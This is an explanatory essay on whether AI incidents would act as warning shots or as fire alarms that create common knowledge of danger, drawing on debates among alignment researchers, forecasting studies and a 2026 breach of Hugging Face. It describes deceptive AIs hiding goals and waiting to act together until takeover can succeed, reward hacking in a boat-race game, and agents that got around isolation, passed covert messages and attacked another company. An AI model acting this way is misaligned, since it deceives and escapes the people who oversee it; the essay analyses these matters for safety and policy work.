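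If he was right, either nearly all the AIs would have the goals their makers intended or nearly none would. He was particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI has other goals and hides them by behaving well in training. If the first advanced AI was deceptive and nobody noticed in training, its many near-copies could wait and turn on people together, at a point when nobody could undo the damage. So he thought a warning shot for this danger was unlikely.

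Deceptive AIs are less likely to give a warning if they all behave alike. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten of them each have a 10% chance of moving too early and getting caught. If they act independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets caught. If they all do the same thing at the same time, the chance is only 10%.

Shah doubted that similar algorithms would lead to similar goals. Companies would fine-tune their AIs, or train them further for particular jobs, and he thought an AI's goals depended heavily on this training. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every job, fine-tuning mostly specifies which job it should do.

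Shah also thought Hubinger was in effect assuming that AIs as a group would jump suddenly from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal. He listed five ways people might get a warning first.

| How people might get a warning | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something that shows stronger versions would deceive people | Not really a demonstration of a deceptive AI |
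| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and gets caught | Less likely, because AIs acting together are harder to foil |
| An AI that is about to be replaced tries a plan that it knows will probably fail | Less likely, because its successor would probably share its goals |
| A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Similarity makes no difference, but this isn't a warning shot, because the AI has done no harm |
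| Another AI demonstrates it | Less likely, and Shah agreed |

In the first and fourth rows, Hubinger disputed only whether what happened would count as a warning shot, not whether it would happen. He added that if an AI was too incompetent to hide its deception, its makers should find out during training and not release it. He agreed that if Shah counted that discovery as a warning shot, similarity wouldn't make warning shots of that kind less likely.

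### The boat race

Shah did count one such case as a "minor warning shot" about giving an AI the wrong reward. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for scoring points rather than for finishing. The program learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets and never completed the race. Shah didn't understand why the example had been so influential when the lesson seemed so clear.

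Kokotajlo said he might have higher standards for what counted as a warning shot. He had imagined something that killed somebody or cost millions of dollars. He was confident that evidence of danger "will abound", and he counted the boat race as an example. But it hadn't woken most people up, which he saw as the purpose of a warning shot. His March 2020 definition had required a warning shot to change minds but not to cause harm, so he seems to have concluded that only harm would change enough minds.

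Shah replied by considering what would make people in power care. He thought politicians would need a consensus among experts and a simple explanation of what could go wrong. Each expert would need either compelling evidence, which would differ from expert to expert, or a consensus among other experts and common knowledge of that consensus. He agreed that serious harm would be more compelling, but thought that problems caught during training could certainly create a consensus.

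Shah's two ways that experts might be persuaded nearly match the distinction between a warning shot and a fire alarm. Compelling evidence can convince experts one at a time, without any of them knowing about the others. An expert who finds the evidence inconclusive may still be persuaded by a consensus, but only if she knows it exists. Nobody in the discussion followed this up, and the participants went back to how much harm an event had to do to count as a warning shot.

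Shah didn't think the boat race was strong evidence either. Many experts believed that existing methods would never produce AGI, and the race gave them no evidence about whether an AI built in some other way would have common sense. He quoted Alex Irpan, who worked on the same kind of training and had been annoyed when the example came out because he thought its point was "blindingly obvious". Irpan later realised it was the most compelling video of the problem, and noted that people had shown it in several presentations.

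This may explain why the video had the influence that puzzled Shah. Specialists learned very little from it, but a speaker could show it to a whole room, and everyone could see that the others had understood. Like the siren in Grace's account, it gave worried people something to point to. This explanation is a guess, and people who all know that the boat went round in circles may still not think that anyone needs to act.

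Hubinger disliked Shah's use of the term because "warning shot" suggested actual harm or danger. He proposed "canary" or "wake-up call" instead. Shah wondered whether he should just say "evidence", since he usually cared only about the broad category. Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition, "and thus the probability of warning shots", mostly because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did. Part of that change came from counting more events as warning shots, and the rest came from a new opinion about people, because Shah's experience suggested that experts would respond to lesser evidence.

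Once Hubinger learned that Shah was counting what researchers find in training as warning shots, he said much of their disagreement "might just be a different understanding of the term". He still saw a difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

### What the definition didn't settle

In a parallel exchange, Kokotajlo and Shah argued about whether a lack of warnings would require a sudden jump in AI abilities. Kokotajlo distinguished an AI's ability to take over the world from its abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. All three could improve gradually, but if AIs became good at deception and at judging their chances first, they wouldn't attempt a takeover until they were likely to succeed. The threshold calculation in the previous section assumed that an AI could hide its goals and estimate its chances.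 Kokotajlo's argument adds the condition that AIs develop these skills before they are able to take over.

He compared this to a captain who suspects his crew might mutiny. Suppose that twelve of the twenty sailors are enough to seize the ship, and that one more turns against the captain each week. Nothing happens for eleven weeks, and he loses the ship in the twelfth, even though discontent has grown steadily. The captain gets a warning only if somebody miscounts and rebels too soon.

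Kokotajlo said that mutineers also have to wait until common knowledge spreads among them. A sailor who hates the captain but doesn't know who else does is in much the same position as Carla. Hubinger's similar AIs might avoid this problem, because a copy could predict what the other copies would do by considering what it would do itself. Shah was less sure that similarity would help so much, because people are very similar and still fail to cooperate, and even identical AIs could conflict if each wanted something for itself.

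Shah accepted that people might never see an AI try to take over the world and fail, but he didn't think this was very relevant to predicting the future. The warnings he had in mind were deceptions that succeeded, such as an AI persuading a chief executive to hand over all the company's money and then using it for something else. Kokotajlo objected that the executive would try to get the money back, or at least shut the AI down, so the AI would have reason to wait. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that used the money to build a copy of itself in North Korea.

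Shah asked why the same reasoning didn't prove that no human would deceive another before being able to take over the world. Kokotajlo answered that humans were like AIs in a slow takeoff with many different systems, which he thought probably wouldn't happen. Shah thought humans were more alike than AIs would be. People all grow up in fairly similar environments, whereas developers had trained GPT-3 to produce text and AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins.

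Kokotajlo later distinguished "strong" warning shots, which are failed takeover attempts, from "weak" ones, which are lesser failures, like the restaurant AI that gave away meals. He expected various weak warning shots but thought they would make institutions only moderately more cautious, whereas a strong one would make them much more cautious. Shah thought weak ones could also cause a major increase in caution, if people weren't already very cautious. He suspected most people didn't expect strong warning shots and usually meant weak ones when they used the term.

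Hubinger then proposed defining a warning shot for a problem as a case where an AI already in use causes obvious, real-world harm because of that problem. Deception that researchers found in a laboratory test wouldn't count, but an AI that misbehaved after its release while trying to avoid detection would. Shah said this was roughly how he used the term, except that he wouldn't automatically rule out laboratory cases.

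That didn't end the argument, so they weren't arguing only about a word. Hubinger still expected that people would get no warning shot at all for deception. Kokotajlo asked Shah whether this was at least plausible without a sudden jump, and Shah said it wasn't. Kokotajlo suggested that they give numbers, and Shah did. His figures assume that there is no sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs that could deliberately cause that much damage are doing a significant amount of work.

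| Severity | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it seems to be grasping it | Had already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
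| Major, and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Strong | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Shah thought the specific examples were somewhat implausible, and he gave the last row 20% mainly because he couldn't rule it out. He left out takeover attempts that other AIs stop, because people would already have lost control in those cases.

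All three men thought a strong warning shot unlikely, though Kokotajlo said he had come across several people who took the idea seriously, possibly including Christiano, whom he might have misunderstood. The three still disagreed about crimes like embezzlement. Shah gave them a 90% chance, while Hubinger expected deceptive AIs to cause no harm that people could learn from in time. Their disagreement may be slightly smaller than it looks, because one of Shah's moderate examples is an AI that helps minors find drugs and alcohol online, which needn't involve deception. But by this point they were using nearly the same definition, so most of the disagreement must come from different expectations about whether a deceptive AI would do anything visibly wrong before it could get away with everything, and whether such AIs, if there were many, would all act at once.

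Later discussions added a little about how similar AI systems would be to each other. One post gave two reasons to think that AI models behave more alike as they get larger, though its author wasn't sure this ruled out important differences between them. A commenter suggested that developers would use similar designs if they merely thought they had solved alignment. For example, if the American and Chinese militaries both believed the risk was small, they might build very similar AI generals, all secretly planning to betray them.

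### Slow takeoff by definition

In the exchange with Shah, Kokotajlo remarked in passing that people should define slow takeoff partly by the presence of warning shots. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also lists warning shots among the things that matter about a takeoff. This makes sense because people who ask whether takeoff will be slow usually want to know whether they will have a chance to react, and growth in world output may be a poor guide to that.

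But if a takeoff counts as slow only when it includes warning shots, the prediction that a slow takeoff will bring warning shots is true by definition. That definition can also mislead people about probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that progress will be gradual, and a 60% chance that gradual progress will bring warning shots. The chance of both is then 42%, but somebody who hears "70% chance of a slow takeoff" and thinks the term includes warning shots will believe it is 70%.

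Kokotajlo didn't make this mistake. He had just argued that progress could be continuous without any warning shots, and by his definition such a takeoff wouldn't be slow. But others might, because people often treat "slow" and "continuous" as synonyms. Larsen complained in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that it is "easy to smuggle in" other ideas with "slow takeoff", such as that people will have recognized the danger or that alignment will be much easier. Davidson avoided the problem by treating warning shots as *correlated* with takeoff speed, so people can still ask how strong the correlation is.

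One reader of the list wanted to add "foreseeability", or perhaps replace warning shots with it. A takeoff would not be foreseeable if someone built an AI with some transformative ability when most actors, weighted by influence, thought such an AI very unlikely to arrive within a year. Like Yudkowsky's essay, this concerns whether people anticipate AI's abilities, and it doesn't require an accident. But it isn't a fire alarm, because every influential person could expect the AI without knowing that the others did.

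The same reader objected that people fire real warning shots on purpose, to communicate a threat. When a warship fires across a smuggler's bow, both crews know what the shot means, and each knows that the other knows. An AI that embezzles money isn't trying to communicate anything, so its victims have to work out what the theft means. A literal warning shot is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than a metaphorical one is.

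### Did people confuse warning shots with fire alarms?

Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed about how broad the term "warning shot" was, but none of them confused it with "fire alarm". There is less evidence of people confusing the two terms than of disagreement over breadth. According to one version of the EA Forum's topic page, people sometimes used both terms as synonyms for "warning sign", the page's name for any event that raises concern. The page appears to have cited Kokotajlo's question for one usage and McCluskey's scenarios for the other.

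The clearest example is a MIRI newsletter from early 2021, which recommended a talk by the AI researcher Connor Leahy. He had argued that "GPT-3 is our last warning shot" for coordinating on aligning AGI. The newsletter didn't necessarily endorse this, and added that Yudkowsky "would certainly object to any claim that something is a fire alarm for AGI". But the quoted claim was about a warning shot. Yudkowsky had allowed for signs that weren't alarms, and had called AlphaGo a possible shot across the bow, so he could have accepted Leahy's description without contradicting his own essay.

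Leahy was talking about coordination, and an event that gets people to coordinate does at least part of a fire alarm's job. If the newsletter's writer had that in mind, the objection makes sense. But the objection would then need an argument that the people who saw GPT-3 couldn't tell how others had interpreted it.

"Warning shot" has also been used for something more like a fire alarm. A commenter on Christiano's economic forecast worked out that US output would have to double several times before it could double within a year, and concluded that "we'll be getting a warning shot over the next few years". This forecast describes an economic boom, with nothing going wrong. The boom would be a very public sign of what AI can do, so it would be closer to a fire alarm in AISafety.info's sense, if people agreed about what it meant. Another commenter kept the two ideas separate. They expected policymakers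 to take AGI seriously after seeing its large economic effects, but used "warning shots" only for disasters that would lead to regulation, as disasters had with nuclear energy.

Confusing fire alarms with warning shots can lead to bad inferences. Yudkowsky claims that people can always dispute what a sign of AGI means, but that isn't a reason to expect few accidents. A long series of accidents wouldn't refute him either, because people might learn from each one privately and still not know whether anyone else was ready to act.

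### How much the distinction explains

The difference between private evidence and common knowledge arguably explains very little about these arguments. Shah mentioned common knowledge in 2020 without confusing it with evidence, and he and Hubinger kept disagreeing. Other people who weren't confused about the terms later had the same dispute. One commenter thought that if developers failed to remove AIs' bad tendencies, people would observe those tendencies in the real world "well before the scale of killing everyone", even if nobody had seen them in the laboratory. An opponent agreed that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs to come later, and that this could provide a warning. But the opponent still thought an AI that could confidently take over would be in a significantly new situation, and attributed the disagreement to a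 "brute difference in intuition".

The sceptic could add that common knowledge comes in degrees, and that the events in Shah's list become more public as the harm gets worse. Only a few specialists hear about a robot hand that fools its trainers, but an AI blowing up a building would be front-page news, and everyone could be fairly sure that everyone else had seen it. A large enough warning shot would meet the looser standard of common *p*-belief without anyone having set up an alarm, so people might need only the distinction between weak and strong warning shots.

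This is true of the event itself, but people can all know about an event without knowing how the others interpret it. After the explosion, some of the ten laboratory heads might blame the AI's design, while others might blame the army for putting it in charge of weapons.

The distinction also helps answer how much caution a weak warning shot would produce, a question Kokotajlo and Shah left open. Suppose a laboratory test catches an AI lying to its operators and convinces seven of the ten heads. If none of the seven knows that the others are convinced, they will probably test their own systems more carefully, since that is worth doing whatever their rivals do, but they will continue their training runs. That is roughly the moderate increase in caution that Kokotajlo expected. If the seven announce together that they would stop if the others did, a joint pause becomes possible, which would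 be a major increase of the kind Shah expected. Either man could therefore have been right about the same test result, depending on what the seven knew about one another.

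## What would turn an AI incident into common knowledge of danger?

A joint pause needs more than an incident that everyone has heard of. If the escaped agent from the first section made the front pages, the escape would be common knowledge among the ten laboratory heads, but what it meant would not be if one head concluded that AI agents seek power and another blamed a badly configured server. Even if they all took it as a sign of danger, one might want to pause while another might decide that her rivals were careless and that she had better stay ahead of them.

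More facts may not settle such disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares what leading proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concludes that they differ mostly in their causal models and forecasts rather than in their values. People with different causal models can often each fit the same incident into their own model.

### Sydney and the near miss

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), the essayist Gwern thought the response to Sydney showed why there would be no warning shots. He argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so the same incident can look like a warning to one person and like a minor bug that engineers can easily patch to another. Gwern attributed the latter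 view to Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran Bing.

Some people dismiss AI deception as theoretical but promise to care once there is a warning shot, in which an AI tries to deceive somebody and does no real harm. Gwern called this viciously circular. If they count an event as a warning shot only when it convinces them, their promise does not commit them to taking any particular event seriously.

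Gwern also expected a real case to look silly. The remark about "adorable" failures, which a reader copied under the post about warning shots as cavalry, was his. He compared such failures to a small child coldly threatening to kill a parent. Adults laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has that assurance about AI. People joked about Sydney's outbursts and set them to music. A newer model from Meta could produce a Sydney-like character, presumably because Meta had trained it on web pages about the original, and Gwern expected people to be indifferent.

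People can respond to a near miss by saying either that it was frighteningly close or that nothing bad happened. Gwern's example was the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, which some people cite as proof that the danger was exaggerated. He thought many industrial accidents happen this way. Workers get away with one fault after another and stop worrying, and investigators find a long list of warnings only after the explosion.

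The reassuring response has some logic to it. Suppose Carla thinks a certain kind of near miss turns into a disaster either 1% or 20% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. After ten near misses and no disaster, she should be 89% confident of the lower rate, and her estimate of the chance that the next one becomes a disaster should fall from about 10% to 3%. But if she had assumed that near misses never happened, hearing about ten of them should worry her. Her calculation also treats the eleventh as similar to the first ten, which is a poor assumption if each involves a more capable AI than the last.

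Gwern treated "warning shot" and Yudkowsky's "fire alarm" as synonyms, but his argument is weaker against fire alarms because people can obey an alarm while they disagree about what it means. The circularity also disappears if people describe the event beforehand without mentioning whether it will convince them.

### Elmore's case against waiting

Holly Elmore, who wrote the cavalry post, founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She had often heard allies say that all they could do was hope for warning shots. She thought it callous to hope for a disaster, and doubted that one would have the effect they wanted.

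In her example, an AI that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it decides that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some who accept the finding start to debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. The next event causes less worry because people feel they have heard it before.

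Elmore accepted that warning shots are attractive partly because they create common knowledge. A person who reacts strongly to the news can assume that others feel the same, and needn't be the one to bring it up. But this works only if many people around her do feel the same, and Elmore thought that depended on what they had believed before the incident.

She gave ChatGPT as an example of a warning shot that worked on her. She knew that many linguists thought a machine would need built-in rules of grammar to talk like a person. When ChatGPT did so without them, she concluded that AI would surpass people in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. Plenty of other people were also surprised by ChatGPT but carried on as before.

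She therefore advised persuading people now with existing evidence, since a later warning would help only those who understood it. One reader agreed about the groundwork but thought campaigners should still plan differently if politicians' attention was likely to come in short bursts. Another thought accidents were useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study in detail, as air crashes do; private evidence is enough for that.

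### How far sceptics expected to move

Researchers have described possible events in advance and asked people how much each would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports one such study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), and the other eleven were experts worried about AI.

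At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

Participants also estimated what the risk would be if certain things happened by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and at least an hour on a few.

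| What happens by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' chance that it happens | Sceptics' risk by 2100 if it does | Worried group's risk by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | An hour | 1% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Nearly the same finding | Ten minutes | 1% | 0.25% | 20% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | Ten minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
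| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | Ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | An hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | Ten minutes | 5% | 1.0% | 28% |

The forum post that required a warning shot to win over more than half of policy-makers cites two of these results. It correctly reports that sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.0% if evaluators found an AI that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. But it wrongly says the estimate would rise only to 0.25% after a disaster with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. That figure comes from the question about a single, smaller disaster. For the larger one, sceptics said 0.32% when they answered quickly and 1.3% when they took an hour.

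The post's author remarked that 1% "is still not much", but it may be enough to justify action. Some of the sceptics themselves considered a 1% risk high. In Carla and Dev's game, the harm was ten times the loss from postponing. If it were a thousand times that loss, postponing together would gain them nothing at a risk of 0.1%. At 1% it would gain each of them 9, as much as in the original game, where the danger was certain. So people can agree that action is justified even if their estimates of the danger still differ widely.

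These forecasts are very rough. The sample was tiny, and nobody knows how accurate people are at such conditional forecasts. The sceptics' answer about nearly the same finding was four times higher when they spent an hour on it. After an hour's thought, the worried group's median for the two disasters was 17%, lower than their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. That range supports Gwern's point that people can disagree about what a disaster would mean even when they know its size. The forecasters may also have pictured different events. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe may imagine a case that barely meets the definition.

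Both groups paid attention to what people like themselves would come to believe. Sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if the median superforecaster became worried. They wouldn't change it if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, whereas the worried group would then lower theirs to 6%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the importance of peers as notable. It says participants more likely took their peers' views as a sign of new evidence than simply deferred to them. Either way, news that other people have become worried can itself be persuasive, but only if those people are peers.

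### Preparing people for a warning

The 2026 post that lists suddenness as a condition for a successful warning shot also lists seven others. The event must be likely to happen, come early enough, make a visceral impression and surprise people. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. A workable policy must also be ready, with people in a position to promote it.

If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them only 17% of the time. The conditions aren't actually independent, since a very severe event is likely to be both shocking and surprising. But the post's examples show how even a severe event can fail to meet them all. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as they still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from. People might also want more AI, to develop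 vaccines. Armed robots are frightening to watch, but the war in Ukraine has gradually made them familiar.

The amount of damage doesn't reliably predict how people will react, either. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, and few outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States. The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

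The post grades possible events on every condition except the last, whether a policy is ready, because that depends little on the event. People therefore have the most control over this condition. None of the eight conditions covers whether people will know how others interpreted the event, though suddenness comes close.

A warning must be surprising, and Elmore thinks people must also be prepared for it. Both are possible because people can think an event very unlikely and still know what they would conclude from it. The sceptics, for example, gave the evaluators' finding only a 1% chance, but expected it to multiply their estimate of the risk by ten if it happened.

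Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also argue for preparation in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think any disaster that people survive will involve an AI far weaker than the ones they fear most, so others can easily draw a different lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricks an AI into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies might say the AI was too stupid to notice and the answer is to build smarter ones.

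The two men also doubted that AI companies could learn from a warning even if they took it seriously. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its makers can't trace the cause in this way, so they retrain it until it misbehaves less often.

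They compared AI to biological research. Before COVID-19, some experts worried that laboratory accidents might start a pandemic, particularly where researchers were making viruses more dangerous. In their view, the pandemic should have been an ideal moment to ban the riskiest experiments, whether or not one had caused it, yet by August 2025 they saw little global restriction. They contrasted this with the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the attacks as an excuse.

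The Iraq example supports their claim that prepared people can turn a shock into action, but it is also a reason for caution, because the officials' existing plans mattered more than what the attacks showed. AI companies may also have a plan ready, which is to build stronger AI for defence. So for an alarm to be useful, people need to prepare a response and tie it in advance to an event that would justify it.

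### A threshold agreed in advance

Grace pointed out that somebody has to build a fire alarm, and the same is probably true of an alarm for AI. The most direct way to build one is to agree on a threshold before anything reaches it. The ten laboratory heads might agree that if any model copied itself to an outside server without permission, all ten would stop training larger models for three months. A public report that this had happened would then be enough, because they would already have agreed on how to treat the event and what they had to do, even if they disagreed about why it happened.

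A vague threshold can't turn an incident into common knowledge of danger, because people who accept the threshold can still disagree about whether the incident met it. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote before the incidents of summer 2026 that much more significant action on AI might eventually be justified, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". One reader of the forum post on convincing warning shots had the better idea that researchers could describe a demonstration to politicians or generals before running it, and ask them to agree that something had to be done if it worked.

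Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows another weakness. The 2023 policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change has some justification, because a laboratory that postpones alone in Carla and Dev's game loses 4 and prevents no harm. But a company is most likely to abandon such a pledge when its rivals are close behind, when it has the most to lose by pausing and they most need to know what it will do. The new condition also does little to reassure them, because a promise to pause only from a comfortable lead gives Dev a reason to catch up, whereas a promise to pause if he pauses gives him a reason to pause.

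If a party can change its own threshold, others have less reason to rely on that threshold even before it changes. Suppose Dev thinks there is a 90% chance that Carla will obey her rule if it is still in force, but a 40% chance that she will have rewritten it by then. He can put only a 54% chance on her pausing. When the probability of danger is 0.3, he needs that chance to be 67% before he will pause too, so he carries on. He could rely on the rule more if Carla could change it only with the other laboratories' consent or after a year's notice.

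A threshold can also trigger a false alarm. A harmless program might copy itself to an outside server because an engineer wrote a careless script, and ten laboratories would lose three months' work. If the laboratories' heads narrowed the definition to prevent this, they might miss a real escape that fell outside it. The company running the test may also have an incentive to find nothing.

### An authority that declares the danger

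People could instead appoint an authority to decide whether an incident is serious. An authority can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, which a fixed threshold can't do. Its declaration makes it common knowledge that the authority considers the danger real. If everyone trusts it, and knows that the others do, they can also treat its interpretation of the incident as settled. But they will know what to do only if the authority has the power to direct the response or they have already agreed on one. In the filmed test that Grace described, the person in the vest told people to leave rather than only announcing a fire.

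Rosenberg and colleagues' study shows how many details such an authority would have to settle. They planned to say that AI had "caused" a disaster only if more than 80% of a panel chosen beforehand believed that the deaths or damage wouldn't have reached the stated level without advances in AI since 2022. A terrorist's use of AI to make a far more dangerous bioweapon would count, but the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not, since similar violence could have happened without them.

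The panel was to consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study and supports work on AI risk. Such a panel might be good enough for settling forecasts, but sceptics who ignored alignment researchers' opinions might ignore it too. For a question about regulation, the study proposed a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each side. An authority meant to raise an alarm would probably need a similar balance, because Carla has to believe that Dev will accept its judgement.

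Even a declaration may not reach the public. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that political groups now live in separate realities selected by algorithms, and may no longer hear warnings as people once did. A declaration could then be public without becoming common knowledge, because people on one side wouldn't know what the other side had heard. This is less of a problem among ten laboratory heads than across a country.

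An authority doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose serious danger arises in 5% of years, and the authority declares an emergency in 90% of those years and 10% of the safe ones. When it declares an emergency, the danger is real only about 32% of the time. That is enough to make postponing together worthwhile for Carla and Dev, as long as each is at least 64% confident that the other will respond.

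But after several false alarms, each may expect the other to ignore the next one. If their confidence that the other will respond falls to 60%, both carry on, even though both know the authority is as accurate as before. False alarms can therefore make an alarm ineffective without making anyone doubt its accuracy. They do less harm if people see one another respond to them, as in a fire drill.

An authority that fears false alarms may keep quiet for too long. People might then take its silence to mean that all is well, and ignore evidence that would have worried them if there had been no authority.

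### A joint public statement

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

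The statement showed readers, and the signatories themselves, who was willing to be seen taking extinction seriously, though it contained no new evidence about AI. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of sounding foolish could now point to the list, much as Grace's cautious person can point to a siren. One of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because public attitudes had shifted, "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures", which was very likely this one. Learning that others were worried made the participant worry less, because a coordinated slowdown then seemed more likely.

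But the statement created very little common knowledge beyond the signatories' concern. They didn't say how likely extinction was or when the danger might arrive, and they didn't promise to do anything. A company head could sign it because she wanted a pause, or because she wanted governments to fund research while her company kept developing AI. The broad wording probably helped attract so many names, but it also meant no signatory could tell from the statement what the others would do.

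The leading companies went on to train more powerful models. To an onlooker, this may have looked like the actor at Brown glancing at the alarm and returning to his task. It could even have made things worse by creating common knowledge that people can call AI an extinction risk and still build it. Repeated statements can also lose their effect. One reader of a post on preparing for warning shots thought that AI safety advocates could make only so many alarming claims before people stopped listening.

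A statement could instead contain a conditional promise, like the raised hands in the first section. Carla and Dev might each sign a pledge to postpone that takes effect only if both sign, so neither risks postponing alone. If Dev doesn't sign, Carla carries on and gets 0 instead of the −4 she would get by postponing alone. If he does, each gets 10*p* − 1. Signing is therefore worthwhile for Carla whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1 and there is any chance that Dev will sign. Without the pledge, she might have needed to be at least 67% confident that he would postpone.

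Such a pledge would make the required action common knowledge, even if the two still disagreed about what the incident had shown. It could fail if they signed in response to a false alarm, or if one of them was willing to cheat. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

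## Were the AI incidents of 2026 warning shots, fire alarms or neither?

When AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the leading AI companies had no pledge like Carla and Dev's. Other companies soon admitted to similar incidents. Over the next few months, employees signed a letter, laboratories paused some of their work and the White House announced an accord. These actions could look like people finally responding to an alarm.

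To judge whether the 2026 incidents were warning shots or fire alarms, we need to know who learned something new from them, whether those people knew that others had learned it too and interpreted it the same way, and whether anyone who had been waiting for others then acted. The last question matters most, because a company can stop work to repair its own security or placate angry politicians without knowing what its rivals believe.

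### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, left messages for one another on an improvised board and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test, but none of this improved their scores.

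METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had taken part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The table shows the stages in which the public learned about the attack, reconstructed from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

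| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken in, and the company didn't know whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had worked together through a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of events between 7 and 13 July |

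The news on 16 July was that an AI could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and readers could reasonably suppose that a criminal was behind it. On 21 July they learned that a leading laboratory had lost control of its own system, which made the attack a story about AI safety as well as cybercrime. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had already reported it as one of the first documented attacks of its kind, so an article in the Hindustan Times exaggerates when it claims that nobody really cared about the first announcement.

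Some people at OpenAI had evidence much earlier. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know this. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and the agents soon set up another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Christiano had worried that engineers might fix small failures so well that nobody would get a medium-sized warning, but OpenAI's staff fixed this one by accident, without understanding what they had fixed.

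Kokotajlo had compared AIs that want to take over to mutineers, who must wait to act until they know about one another. These agents weren't trying to take over the world, but their message board let each one see what the others were doing. One agent stopped because it judged that the attack was outside its task, then carried on when another told it to go ahead. Others read the board, judged that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

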